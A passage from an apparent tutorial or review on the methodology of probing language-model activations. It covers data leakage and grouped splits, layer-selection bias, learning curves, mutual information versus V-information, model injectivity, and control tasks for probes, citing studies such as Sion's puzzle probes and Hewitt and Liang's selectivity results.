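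Artificial data also need to be split by whole families of related examples. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a Gemma model's activations contain information about the path that the model doesn't choose in a small puzzle. Each puzzle describes a network of states with two opening moves, and the model has to answer with the better one. Sion made 16 variants of every base puzzle by renaming states, reordering rules and so on, and kept each family of variants on one side of the split. In the first experiment, four of the probes had to identify particular states on the two paths from six candidates. They scored 80% to 93% on the families used for fitting but only 24% to 31% on new families, where guessing would give 17%. If Sion had split the variants at random, related puzzles would have been on both sides, and the scores on held-out puzzles would probably have fallen between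 those two ranges.

Leakage doesn't always raise the test score. Gao and colleagues split CounterFact in two ways, once at random by row and once with all statements about the same subject kept together. Averaged over six models, the best-layer accuracy of their tuned linear probe was 84.3% with the random split and 85.8% with the grouped one. The accuracy of xRFM, a non-linear alternative, rose from 82.3% to 85.8%, which eliminated the linear probe's lead of 1.9 points. On statements about cities, grouping by city made almost no difference.

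The CounterFact result may arise because the same subject tends to occur in both a true and a false statement. A probe that has learned to associate a subject with "true" will then misclassify the false statement in the test set. Whatever the reason, the choice of split changed which method looked better.

Even when the training and test sets have no subjects in common, their statements can still share the same wording. If every statement has the form "The city of X is in Y", the test supports a claim only about statements of that form. To support a claim about statements in general, the researcher has to hold out whole templates from training. How probes perform when the distribution changes is a separate question.

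### Many tokens from one text

A probing dataset may have 1,000 test tokens but only 50 texts. Tokens from the same text share a topic, an author and much of their context, so if the probe is wrong about one of them, it is more likely to be wrong about the others. Let m be the number of tokens per text and ρ the correlation between the probe's correctness on two tokens from the same text. The information in n tokens is then worth about

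n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 tokens per text and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 tokens are worth about 208, and the interval around 90% accuracy widens from ±1.9 to ±4.1 points. The accuracy itself may still be a fair estimate, as long as no text has tokens in both the training and the test set.

One remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole texts. The researcher draws 50 texts at random with replacement, recalculates the accuracy, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the main test, Sion resampled families of worlds this way. In a later experiment, with 711 usable worlds from 174 families, a probe was 88.6% accurate, with a reported interval of 85.5% to 91.5%, or about ±3 points. Treating the 711 worlds as independent would have given ±2.3 points.

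Dependence can also change the chance level. Sion's later experiment used pairs of worlds in which the right answer switches from one candidate to another. Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe got both worlds right, and to compare the success rate with 25%, the chance that two independent coin tosses would both be right. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, with no information about which answer belongs to which world, gets both right half the time. When Sion simulated such a probe, the planned rule gave a false positive in every simulated dataset.

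Sion therefore changed the rule before recording any activations. The new rule compares accuracy per world with 50%, and tests the difference by randomly flipping the sign of each family's average deviation. The target false alarm rate was 2.5%. In simulations, the rate was about 2.5% for independent answers and 2.2% for opposite ones, with 5,000 datasets of each kind.

### Choosing the best layer

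Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by test accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high even when the training and test sets are split perfectly. If 32 probes all perform at chance on 100 balanced test examples, the accuracy of each has a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should score about 60%. For a layer chosen in advance, 60 correct answers out of 100 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

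With 1,000 test examples, the expected maximum falls to about 53%. It's also lower in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 32 layers amount to fewer than 32 independent attempts. But researchers often also try several token positions, pooling methods and values of λ, and each additional choice they make by test score adds to the bias.

As with λ, the remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and report the score from a third set. Gao and colleagues select the layer this way separately for each random split, and take the lowest layer if layers tie. They also report test accuracy averaged over all layers, which requires no choice of layer.

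A test set can also become a less reliable measure of performance on new examples if researchers repeatedly check the score and change the method in response. Sion fixed all the probes and the criteria for success first, then used the main test set only once. The main probe identified its target in both worlds of a pair 2.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while a simple baseline using features of the text and the model's answer reached 19.5%. Sion left that result unchanged, ran the later experiments on other data and labelled them exploratory.

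### Too few training examples

The mistakes described so far mostly make a label look more recoverable than it is. Too little training data makes it look less recoverable. A probe may fail on new examples even though the right direction exists, because it was trained on too few examples to find that direction among thousands of dimensions.

Gao and colleagues compared a theory of logistic probes on Gaussian data with results from real activations. In the theory, test accuracy depends on the amount of data through the ratio N/d. For each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they trained probes on six different fractions of the data. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86, using whichever λ gave the best agreement. Because d stayed the same within each comparison, the experiment is better evidence that accuracy depends on N in the predicted way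 than that it depends on the ratio N/d.

Sion's later experiment used a *positive control*, a label that a working probe ought to recover. The probe had to identify which of 12 candidates is the first state on the branch that the model chose. The measure is the share of worlds in which the probe picks the right candidate, and guessing gives 8.3%. Unlike a plain linear probe, this one multiplies the activation before the answer with the activation at each candidate's name, through two narrow matrices, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

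| Training worlds | Accuracy on the control |
|---|---|
| about 218 | 39.4% |
| about 421 | 62.1% |
| about 852 | 75.2% |
| more, from 700 families | 88.6% |

The last row also uses a new set of test families, so the final change may not be due to training data alone. Still, the model was the same in every row, and a researcher who had stopped at 218 worlds would have seen 39% and might have concluded that the activations identify the chosen state only poorly.

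The choice of layer had caused a similar misjudgement. Sion first picked layer 56 based on its score on the unchosen branch, but the probes were close to chance at every layer on that branch, so noise mostly determined the choice. The control reached only 39.9% at layer 56, compared with 75.2% at layer 40 with the same data.

A learning curve like this one is an easy way to check any probe that does worse than expected. If held-out accuracy is still climbing at the largest training set, the final figure probably underestimates the accuracy the probe family can reach. When the training loss is low and the held-out loss is high, more data or a stronger penalty may help. When both are high and the optimiser has converged under a weak penalty, more data won't help much, and recovering the label may require another probe family or a different activation.

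Sion had required at least 80% on the control before interpreting any result about the unchosen branch. With the larger training set, the probe met that requirement, and in 75.6% of worlds it correctly predicted how the chosen branch continues. For the unchosen branch, it scored 52.1% on the pairs of worlds designed to rule out shortcuts, which was not significantly different from 50% in Sion's test (p = 0.18). The two successes make a general shortage of data a less convincing explanation for this failure. But as Sion points out, a probe that is sensitive enough for the controls may still miss other kinds of content.

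## What "recoverable" means, and for which reader

Let D be the distribution of examples that a claim covers, V the probe family and r a level of risk. The label y is *recoverable* from the activation h, on D, by V, to risk r, if V contains a probe g with

E[L(g(h), y)] ≤ r

where the average runs over new examples from D. Recoverability therefore has four arguments: the label, the distribution, the probe family and the risk level, which also includes the choice of loss. Tense might be recoverable by linear probes to a cross-entropy of 0.20 nats on sentences with one verb, but only to 0.50 on sentences with several, and a small neural network might reach 0.20 on both. Someone who writes that "tense is recoverable from layer 12" could mean any of these.

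The probe family V determines which functions the reader can apply to the activation. A linear reader can compute little more than weighted sums, while a reader with unlimited computing power can apply any function. The definition requires only that V cont
ain a good enough probe. Whether training finds that probe depends on estimation error.

### From cross-entropy to mutual information

For the unlimited reader, the best probe gives each label its true probability given the activation, p(y|h). The cross-entropy of this probe is the *conditional entropy* H(Y|H), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. (H on its own stands for the activation as a random quantity, and H(·) for entropy.) *Mutual information* is the amount by which the activation reduces the uncertainty:

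I(Y;H) = H(Y) − H(Y|H)

Nobody knows p(y|h) for real activations, but every probe provides a bound. If a probe gives the label the probability q(y|h), its population cross-entropy is

E[−log q(y|h)] = H(Y|H) + E[log(p(y|h) / q(y|h))]

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are right. The conditional entropy is therefore at most the probe's cross-entropy, and

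I(Y;H) ≥ H(Y) − population cross-entropy

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues built a theory of probing on this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a related result by Zhu and Rudzicz, who split a probe's cross-entropy into the entropy of the label, the mutual information and the probe's error.

If a label has two equally common values, its entropy H(Y) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If a probe for that label has a population cross-entropy of 0.20 nats, the activation holds at least 0.49 nats of information about the label, or 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. If 90% of the examples had the same label, H(Y) would be only 0.33 nats, and with the same cross-entropy the lower bound would fall to 0.13 nats.

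Training loss gives no such bound, because the derivation requires the average loss over the true distribution, and the probe has been fitted to the examples that training loss averages over. With coin-toss labels, a training loss close to zero would imply about 0.69 nats of information, when the true amount is zero. Held-out loss estimates the right quantity. If the held-out loss is 0.20 with a 95% interval of ±0.03, a cautious researcher would claim about 0.46 nats instead of 0.49.

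### The argument that the information is always there

If probing means estimating mutual information, two surprising conclusions follow, and Pimentel and colleagues accept both. They need three premises:

1. The purpose of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between the label and the activation.
2. Different inputs always have different activations.
3. Processing cannot increase information. For any function c, c(H) holds at most as much information about the label as H does. This is the *data-processing inequality*.

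*Conclusion:* the activation holds exactly as much information about the label as the input does.

The proof applies the inequality twice. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about tense than the sentence does. No two sentences produce the same activations, so some function maps the activations back to the sentence, even if that function is just an enormous lookup table. The sentence therefore can't hold more information about tense than the activations do, so the two amounts are equal.

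The question "Does this layer contain information about tense?" therefore has the same answer for every layer and every model with unique activations, because the answer depends only on English. Pimentel and colleagues even doubt whether probing makes sense as a scientific endeavour under this reading.

The other conclusion is that the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, however complex it is, because every probe gives a lower bound on the same mutual information. On this view, the common worry that a powerful probe might "learn the task" instead of revealing what the activation encodes is mistaken, because in terms of mutual information the two are the same.

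Their argument concerns BERT, where the activation at every token depends on the whole sentence. In a model that processes text from left to right, "input" has to mean the text up to the token in question.

### Do different inputs have different activations?

In 2020, the premise that different sentences produce different activations rested on a counting argument that addressed only chance collisions. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so it seemed infinitely unlikely that two activations would match by chance. Networks could still produce collisions systematically, because they contain many operations that map different vectors to the same one.

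*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption for models that process text from left to right. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so is this function, and it is then zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly drawn initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. Training preserves this property for any finite number of steps, because a step of gradient descent can move only a measure-zero set of weights into a given set of measure zero.

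They also searched trained models for collisions and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends it to every layer but notes that its assumptions exclude gradient clipping and low-precision training. In his tests on Llama and Qwen models, no prompts collided at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. The evidence for models as people actually train and run them is therefore a large but finite search. However, I(Y;H) would hardly change if a few prompts out of billions did collide.

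So the premise looks sound, and Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from it that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for any label that the input determines, but it doesn't cover labels that depend on something else, such as whether the writer of a sentence was lying.

Their proof also holds at initialisation, which makes the conclusion of Pimentel and colleagues more striking. A network with random weights has learned nothing about tense, yet its activations contain all the information about tense that the text does. Training therefore doesn't increase the mutual information between the activations and tense.

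### What it takes to extract the information

Even when an activation identifies its prompt uniquely, someone still has to work out what the prompt is. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructs the text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it runs the model on candidate next tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But it needs a copy of the model and the activations at all positions. By the theorem, the last activation alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from it as an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the difficulty as computing the answer efficiently, since there is only one correct answer.

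If you attached a grammatical parser to SIPIT, you could call the combination a probe for tense, and it would be very accurate on a random network as well as a trained one. Most people would object that the parser, not the network, had worked out the tense. This is the main reply to Pimentel and colleagues. Researchers who probe a model want to know how easily the information can be extracted, and mutual information doesn't measure that.

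Pimentel and colleagues anticipate this reply and largely accept it. They recommend that future work define *ease of extraction* precisely, and warn that counting layers is not enough, since a wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function.

Their results show why ease matters. They trained probes for parts of speech on BERT's activations and on fastText vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's activations are unique, each one determines its word and hence the word's fastText vector, so they can't hold less information than the fastText vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits from BERT and 0.23 bits from fastText, although the team had trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this to the difficulty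 of learning the mapping from activations to words with limited data.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu and colleagues make ease of extraction precise by fixing the reader in advance. In their definition, a predictive family V is a set of functions f that take either an activation or nothing at all, written ∅, and return a probability for each label. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in V is

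H_V(Y|H) = inf E[−log f[h](y)], over all f in V

where inf is the lowest value that members of V reach or approach. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the predictors see nothing. The *V-information* is the difference:

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|H)

V must also satisfy *optional ignorance*, which means that for any probabilities a member of V can produce, some member produces those same probabilities for every input. Access to the activation therefore can't make the best predictions available in V worse, so V-information is never negative. Linear probes meet this condition because when W = 0, the offset b alone sets the probabilities.

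Without the activation, the best prediction a linear probe with a softmax can make is the frequency of each label, so H_V(Y|∅) equals H(Y). Linear V-information is therefore H(Y) minus the lowest population cross-entropy that linear probes can reach. The probe with a cross-entropy of 0.20 on a balanced label supports the claims that there are at least 0.49 nats of mutual information and that linear probes can use at least that much. If no linear probe can do better than 0.20, the linear V-information is exactly 0.49 nats, but the mutual information could be higher.

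When V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, Xu and colleagues show that V-information is proportional to R², the share of the label's variance that the regression explains, so R² measures the information available to a linear reader.

"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" illustrates the difference between mutual information and V-information with encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, someone who intercepts an RSA-encrypted message and knows the public key can decrypt it, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. But the encrypted text is useless to a realistic reader. If V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the V-information is close to zero before decryption and large afterwards, so decryption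 creates information that V can use.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns a reader who can apply any function, including decryption. The inequality would also hold for V if, for every predictor in V, V also contained the function that decrypts first and then applies that predictor. Linear probes usually don't meet the equivalent condition, because a network's next layer followed by a linear probe is usually not a linear function of the current activation. Linear V-information can therefore rise from one layer to the next. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise argues that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

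### More usable information in deeper layers

When Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, they illustrated this contrast by comparing a photograph of a lion with the file's raw bytes printed in hexadecimal. According to their caption, the printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person escape the lion in time.

In the ResNet-50 experiment, each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so no layer can add information about the image class. The fall in probe error from 0.99 to 0.31 therefore means that later layers put more of that information in a form a linear probe can use.

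Pooling weakens the comparison with the input. Image networks compute many *channels*, each a grid of values covering the image, and Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number before fitting the probe. Pooling the input leaves only three numbers for a whole photograph, one each for red, green and blue, so an error of 0.99 is unsurprising. Later probes had up to 2,048 numbers. But the error also fell where the number of channels stayed the same, from 0.77 to 0.51 over six consecutive measurements with 1,024 channels each. Pooling could still explain part of this drop if the later layers had moved information about positions into the channels, where pooling doesn't destroy it.

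A comparison between two probe families avoids most of this difficulty. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) probed a 24-layer speech model for which of 76 words a recording contained. A linear probe's estimate of mutual information was highest in the middle layers. A richer probe, made of all the model's remaining layers and fine-tuned for the task, always gave a higher estimate than the linear one. The researchers conclude that other layers also had the information about words, but in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

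Choi and colleagues describe the linear probe's shortfall as an error in estimating mutual information. Xu and colleagues would call the same linear result a correct measurement of something else. The second description is more useful for a claim about what linear probes can recover, because no amount of data would remove the shortfall.

### Exclusive-or

In the smallest example of computation creating usable information, the activation has two entries, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is the exclusive-or of the entries, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The activation determines the label completely, so the mutual information between them is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

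For linear probes, the V-information is zero. The score is s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. The two examples with label 1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their scores average to b because the weighted terms cancel. The same is true of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which have label 0. Since cross-entropy is convex in the score, the average loss of each pair is at least the loss at its average score. So no probe can do better than one that gives all four examples the score b, and the best value of b is 0. The cross-entropy is then ln 2, the same as for guessing.

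A linear rule can still classify three of the four examples correctly. With w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 1, the score is −1 for (1, 1) and +1 for the two examples with label 1. But the score for (−1, −1) is +3, so the probe confidently predicts the wrong label. Its accuracy is 75%, yet its cross-entropy is 1.00, well above the 0.69 (ln 2) from giving each label a probability of 0.5. Shrinking the weights and offset by the same factor brings the loss down towards ln 2 but never below it, because the score for the mistake is always three times as large in magnitude as each of the other scores.

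A linear probe can recover exclusive-or to an error rate of 25%, but not to any cross-entropy below ln 2. Whether exclusive-or counts as linearly recoverable therefore depends on the loss, even when the label, the distribution and the probe family stay the same.

Suppose we add a third entry to the activation, the product h₁h₂, which is −1 when the label is 1 and +1 when the label is 0. A weight of −5 on this entry gives a loss of 0.007, and more negative weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The mutual information is still 1 bit because the product is a function of the existing entries, but the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

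Changing the label can have the same effect as adding a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours", assigned from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer. A piece is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move, so colour depends on an exclusive-or. Someone who tried only the colour labels might well have concluded that the board was not linearly recoverable from the model.

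### Accurate probes with a high loss

A high loss doesn't always mean the linear family has failed. Suppose a probe for a balanced label gives every sentence a score of +16 or −16 and is right 95% of the time. Correct answers add almost nothing to the loss, but each mistake adds 16 nats, so the average cross-entropy is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 nats. This is worse than the 0.69 nats from guessing. The resulting lower bound on mutual information is −0.11 nats, which is true but uninformative, because mutual information is never negative.

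Multiplying W and b by 0.184 fixes the problem. The scores become ±2.94, the probability of the predicted label becomes 95%, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.20 nats, while the predicted labels stay the same. The rescaled probe is still linear, so the label was already recoverable to 0.20 nats before the rescaling, and the lower bound on the mutual information is again 0.49 nats. In practice, the researcher would choose the factor using validation data.

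Choi and colleagues prove that a probe's accuracy only loosely constrains its information estimate. For two balanced classes, an accuracy of 95%, and no probability below e^(−16), their formula puts the estimate between −0.77 and 0.66 nats. They suspect that accuracy works well in practice because real probes rarely come near the extremes.

Accuracy does guarantee a minimum amount of mutual information. Given a probe with 95% accuracy, whatever probabilities it reports, one can build another that assigns 95% probability to the label the first picks. The new probe's cross-entropy is 0.20 nats, so the activation and a balanced label share at least 0.49 nats of mutual information. The guarantee doesn't extend to linear V-information because the new probe may not be linear. For exclusive-or, for example, a linear rule can reach 75% accuracy, which implies at least 0.13 nats of mutual information,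 but the linear V-information is zero.

A low loss does limit the error rate. When a two-class probe is wrong, it has assigned the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69 nats. An average cross-entropy of 0.20 nats therefore means the probe is wrong on at most 29% of examples. The actual error rate is often much lower.

### One success and one failure

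A label is recoverable if a good enough probe exists, so finding one such probe is enough to prove the claim. If a fitted probe has low loss on enough new examples from the stated distribution, then V contains a probe with low risk. It doesn't matter how the researcher found the probe or how many other attempts failed, as long as the researcher didn't use the test set to choose it.

When one probe in V fails, by contrast, another may still succeed. The failed probe's optimiser may have stopped early, its penalty may have been too strong, or its training set may have been too small, as in Sion's control task. The probe with a loss of 0.8 failed only because of its scale. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property isn't encoded.

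Still, a linear probe's failure can be strong evidence that no linear probe would do well, if its training loss is high. If some linear probe had a population cross-entropy of 0.30, its average loss on a large training set would also be close to 0.30, and a converged fit without a penalty would do at least as well on that set. A training loss that stays at 0.65 therefore all but rules out such a probe, provided the training set has many more examples than the activation has entries. The argument is hard to apply to neural network probes, whose fitting problem isn't convex.

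Even then, the evidence is only against linear recoverability from that activation. Showing that no probe could succeed requires an argument about how the data was generated. For example, if the model has seen only "She", that word doesn't determine the sentence's tense.

### Linear or richer probes

The best argument for linear probes is that they only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if one recovers tense, the model has already done most of the processing. With a more complex probe, it is less clear how much of the processing the model did. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is *encoded in* a representation from one that is merely *computable from* it. The parser attached to SIPIT is an extreme case of recovering a property that is merely computable.

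They also worry that a very flexible probe could construct a property from random noise, an illusion they trace to small test sets. This measurement problem is not a reason to prefer linear probes on principle. Noise doesn't help predict labels on new examples, so a probe of any complexity whose population cross-entropy is below H(Y) has found real information.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which is also roughly what a single neuron in the next layer can pick up in one step, because that layer starts, usually after a rescaling step, by multiplying the activation by weight matrices. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument, that simple probes may reveal whether later parts of a system can easily use the information. But the rest of the network is not linear and could compute an exclusive-or a layer later, so a linear probe's failure doesn't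 show that the model can't use the information.

The argument for richer probes is that linear ones miss too much. According to Lee and colleagues, some recurrent networks represent a token's position in concentric shells. A linear probe can't separate an inner shell from the one around it because its boundary is flat, but a probe that can compute distance from the centre separates them easily. A linear probe is also the wrong tool for privacy questions, such as whether stored activations could reveal a patient's name, because an attacker would use the best method available.

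Sometimes the choice between linear and non-linear probes makes little difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes to study how models keep track of directions, because a non-linear probe might solve the task on its own. In preliminary experiments, non-linear probes were more accurate, but the same model did better with both kinds of probe, and in both cases accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then declined.

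In other cases the two families give different results, and both can be correct. Pimentel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang compared the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, with its word vectors, which ignore context. A linear probe predicted parts of speech better from the second layer than from the word vectors, but a small neural network didn't. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to distrust the neural network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear result shows only that the information is more accessible in the second layer. Stating V explicitly resolves most of the dispute, because the second layer has more V-information for linear probes but no clear advantage for small neural networks.

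One can also include the probe's complexity in the score instead of choosing a single probe family. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Voita and Titov based on *minimum description length*, in which a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. This gives a single number for ease of extraction, but it depends on how one measures the probe's complexity.

A simpler option is to report results for two families of probes on the same data. If the best linear probe for a balanced label has a cross-entropy of 0.45 nats and a small neural network has 0.20, then linear probes can use about 0.24 nats of information about the label and the network can use at least 0.49. If both had enough training data, the difference of 0.25 nats is information that only a non-linear probe can read.

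## Recoverable compared with what: control labels, untrained networks and simpler inputs

The definition of recoverability includes a risk level r but doesn't specify which values of r would be impressive. A probe with 78% accuracy makes a label recoverable with an error rate of 22%, even if 78% of the examples have the same label and the probe has only learned to predict that label every time. Premise 3 therefore requires the loss to be low relative to a suitable baseline.

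The definition of recoverable requires only a low population risk, so a baseline can't make a recoverable label unrecoverable. But it can change the explanation for the low risk. The probe may have succeeded because of the label frequencies, the words in the input, the network's architecture or something the network learned in training, and each baseline tests one or two of these explanations.

### The commonest label

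One baseline for a probe is to always guess the most common label, which requires no activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) fitted linear probes to the last layer of GPT-2 for several language tasks. On coreference, where the probe has to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, it was right 81.2% of the time, which is 2.9 percentage points above the baseline of 78.3%. On part of speech (noun, verb and so on), it was right 89.6% of the time, which is 77 points above the baseline of 12.6%.

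For cross-entropy, the corresponding baseline is the entropy of the label. On coreference that is 0.52 nats, so a loss of 0.50 would be only slightly better than the baseline.

Beating this baseline shows only that label frequencies alone don't explain the probe's accuracy. It is only weak evidence about what the network has learned, since even random weights preserve the information in the input.

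### A random tag for every word

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well on new sentences just by recognising familiar words, as it could label "cats" plural by recognising the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well such a strategy can work. They used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags, and activations from the first layer of ELMo. For their *control task*, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Cats" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word from the activations and memorise its tag.

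They trained the same kinds of probe on the real and the random tags, and called the difference in accuracy *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

(A rank of 10 means that the linear probe first reduces the activation to ten weighted sums and computes all its scores from those.)

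The sentences, activations, set of tags and training procedure are the same in both columns. The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. Their accuracy on the random tags shows that the large non-linear probe can memorise a tag for almost every word, and that the linear probe can do so for most words. Shrinking the probes reduced this ability while barely lowering their accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, didn't have this effect on the non-linear probes.

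The two accuracies behind the selectivity of 26.0 come from separately trained probes. The probe trained on real tags may have relied on word identity a great deal or very little, so the selectivity doesn't divide its accuracy into 26 points from the model and 71 from memorising.

Labels in a control task can generalise to new sentences, unlike the coin-toss labels of Cover's theorem. If every token had its own random tag, a probe could fit the training set but could only guess on new sentences. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so the tags a probe memorises in training still apply in the test set. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words also occur in training, plus a few correct guesses on the rest. If the data were split by word type, as Conneau and colleagues did for verbs, so that no test word appeared in training, the probe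 could only guess on the control task.

The real and control tasks can also differ in difficulty. In Hewitt and Liang's second real task, the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which match the word with itself, with the first word of the sentence or with the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Remembering one of three rules per word is probably easier than working out the structure of a sentence, so the negative selectivity isn't evidence that the probe found no syntax.

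The opposite problem arises when the real label can almost be looked up from the word. Li and Subramani studied 25 models, giving each word form a random class as a control. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for dictionary forms, even in early layers where linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations mostly explain the high accuracy. However, getting from "walked" to "walk" largely requires remembering which form belongs to which word, just as the control requires remembering which class belongs to which form. Selectivity could have been much higher only if the probes had generalised from some forms of a word to forms they hadn't seen.

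### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is then a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common tag is wrong for 87% of those, the table would be 97.4% accurate despite having no trained parameters.

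They also object to using selectivity to choose between probes. Learning a language involves a lot of memorising, most obviously of its words, so they see no reason to prefer a probe that memorises badly.

Hewitt and Liang found that their less selective, non-linear probe frequently tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, although the word is part of a singular name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the non-linear probe detects a plural ending and a name separately, then combines them into a category that the activation may not contain. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the non-linear probe is more accurate overall, so it should mislead researchers less often. With these default settings, the difference in accuracy is only 0.1 points.

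Pimentel and colleagues are right that low selectivity is a poor reason to reject a probe with a low population loss if the question is whether a label is recoverable. But their objections don't affect the finding that the probe can learn an almost arbitrary tag for each word from ELMo's activations with 92.8% accuracy. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that those activations contain parts of speech in any form other than the identity of the word.

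Li and colleagues question Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. They found that control accuracy also depends on the network that produces the activations. When they randomly reset GPT-2's weights, a linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a non-linear probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. This is probably because a probe has to distinguish words before it can assign their tags, and some activations make words easier to distinguish.

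They also tested a method without a separate probe. It trains a prefix, a series of artificial token vectors placed before the text, so that the frozen model itself outputs the label. On the trained GPT-2, this method scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, the lowest selectivity of the three methods. With random weights, it scored 13.1% on real tags, barely more than always guessing the most common tag would. Judged by the control task, then, this method learns the most on its own of the three, but judged by the untrained network it learns the least.

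Selectivity is useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, because both have the same access to word identity. Differences in selectivity between layers or models are harder to interpret, because control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations.

### Controls for position

The random labels should be assigned according to whatever feature the probe might exploit instead of the intended information. That feature can be the word, but in a sequence it is often the position.

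Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two controls of this kind. Their models answered questions either directly or with written reasoning steps (a *chain of thought*). They took the activation at each token of the chain, inserted it into the direct run at the last position of the prompt, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model did and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

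Earlier research had found that activations from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do better than chance just by estimating how far along the chain an activation was. In the *origin control*, all activations at the same position shared one random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. In the *within-position control*, the researchers shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there. They refitted the probes on each set of modified labels and scored them on questions outside the training data.

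| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

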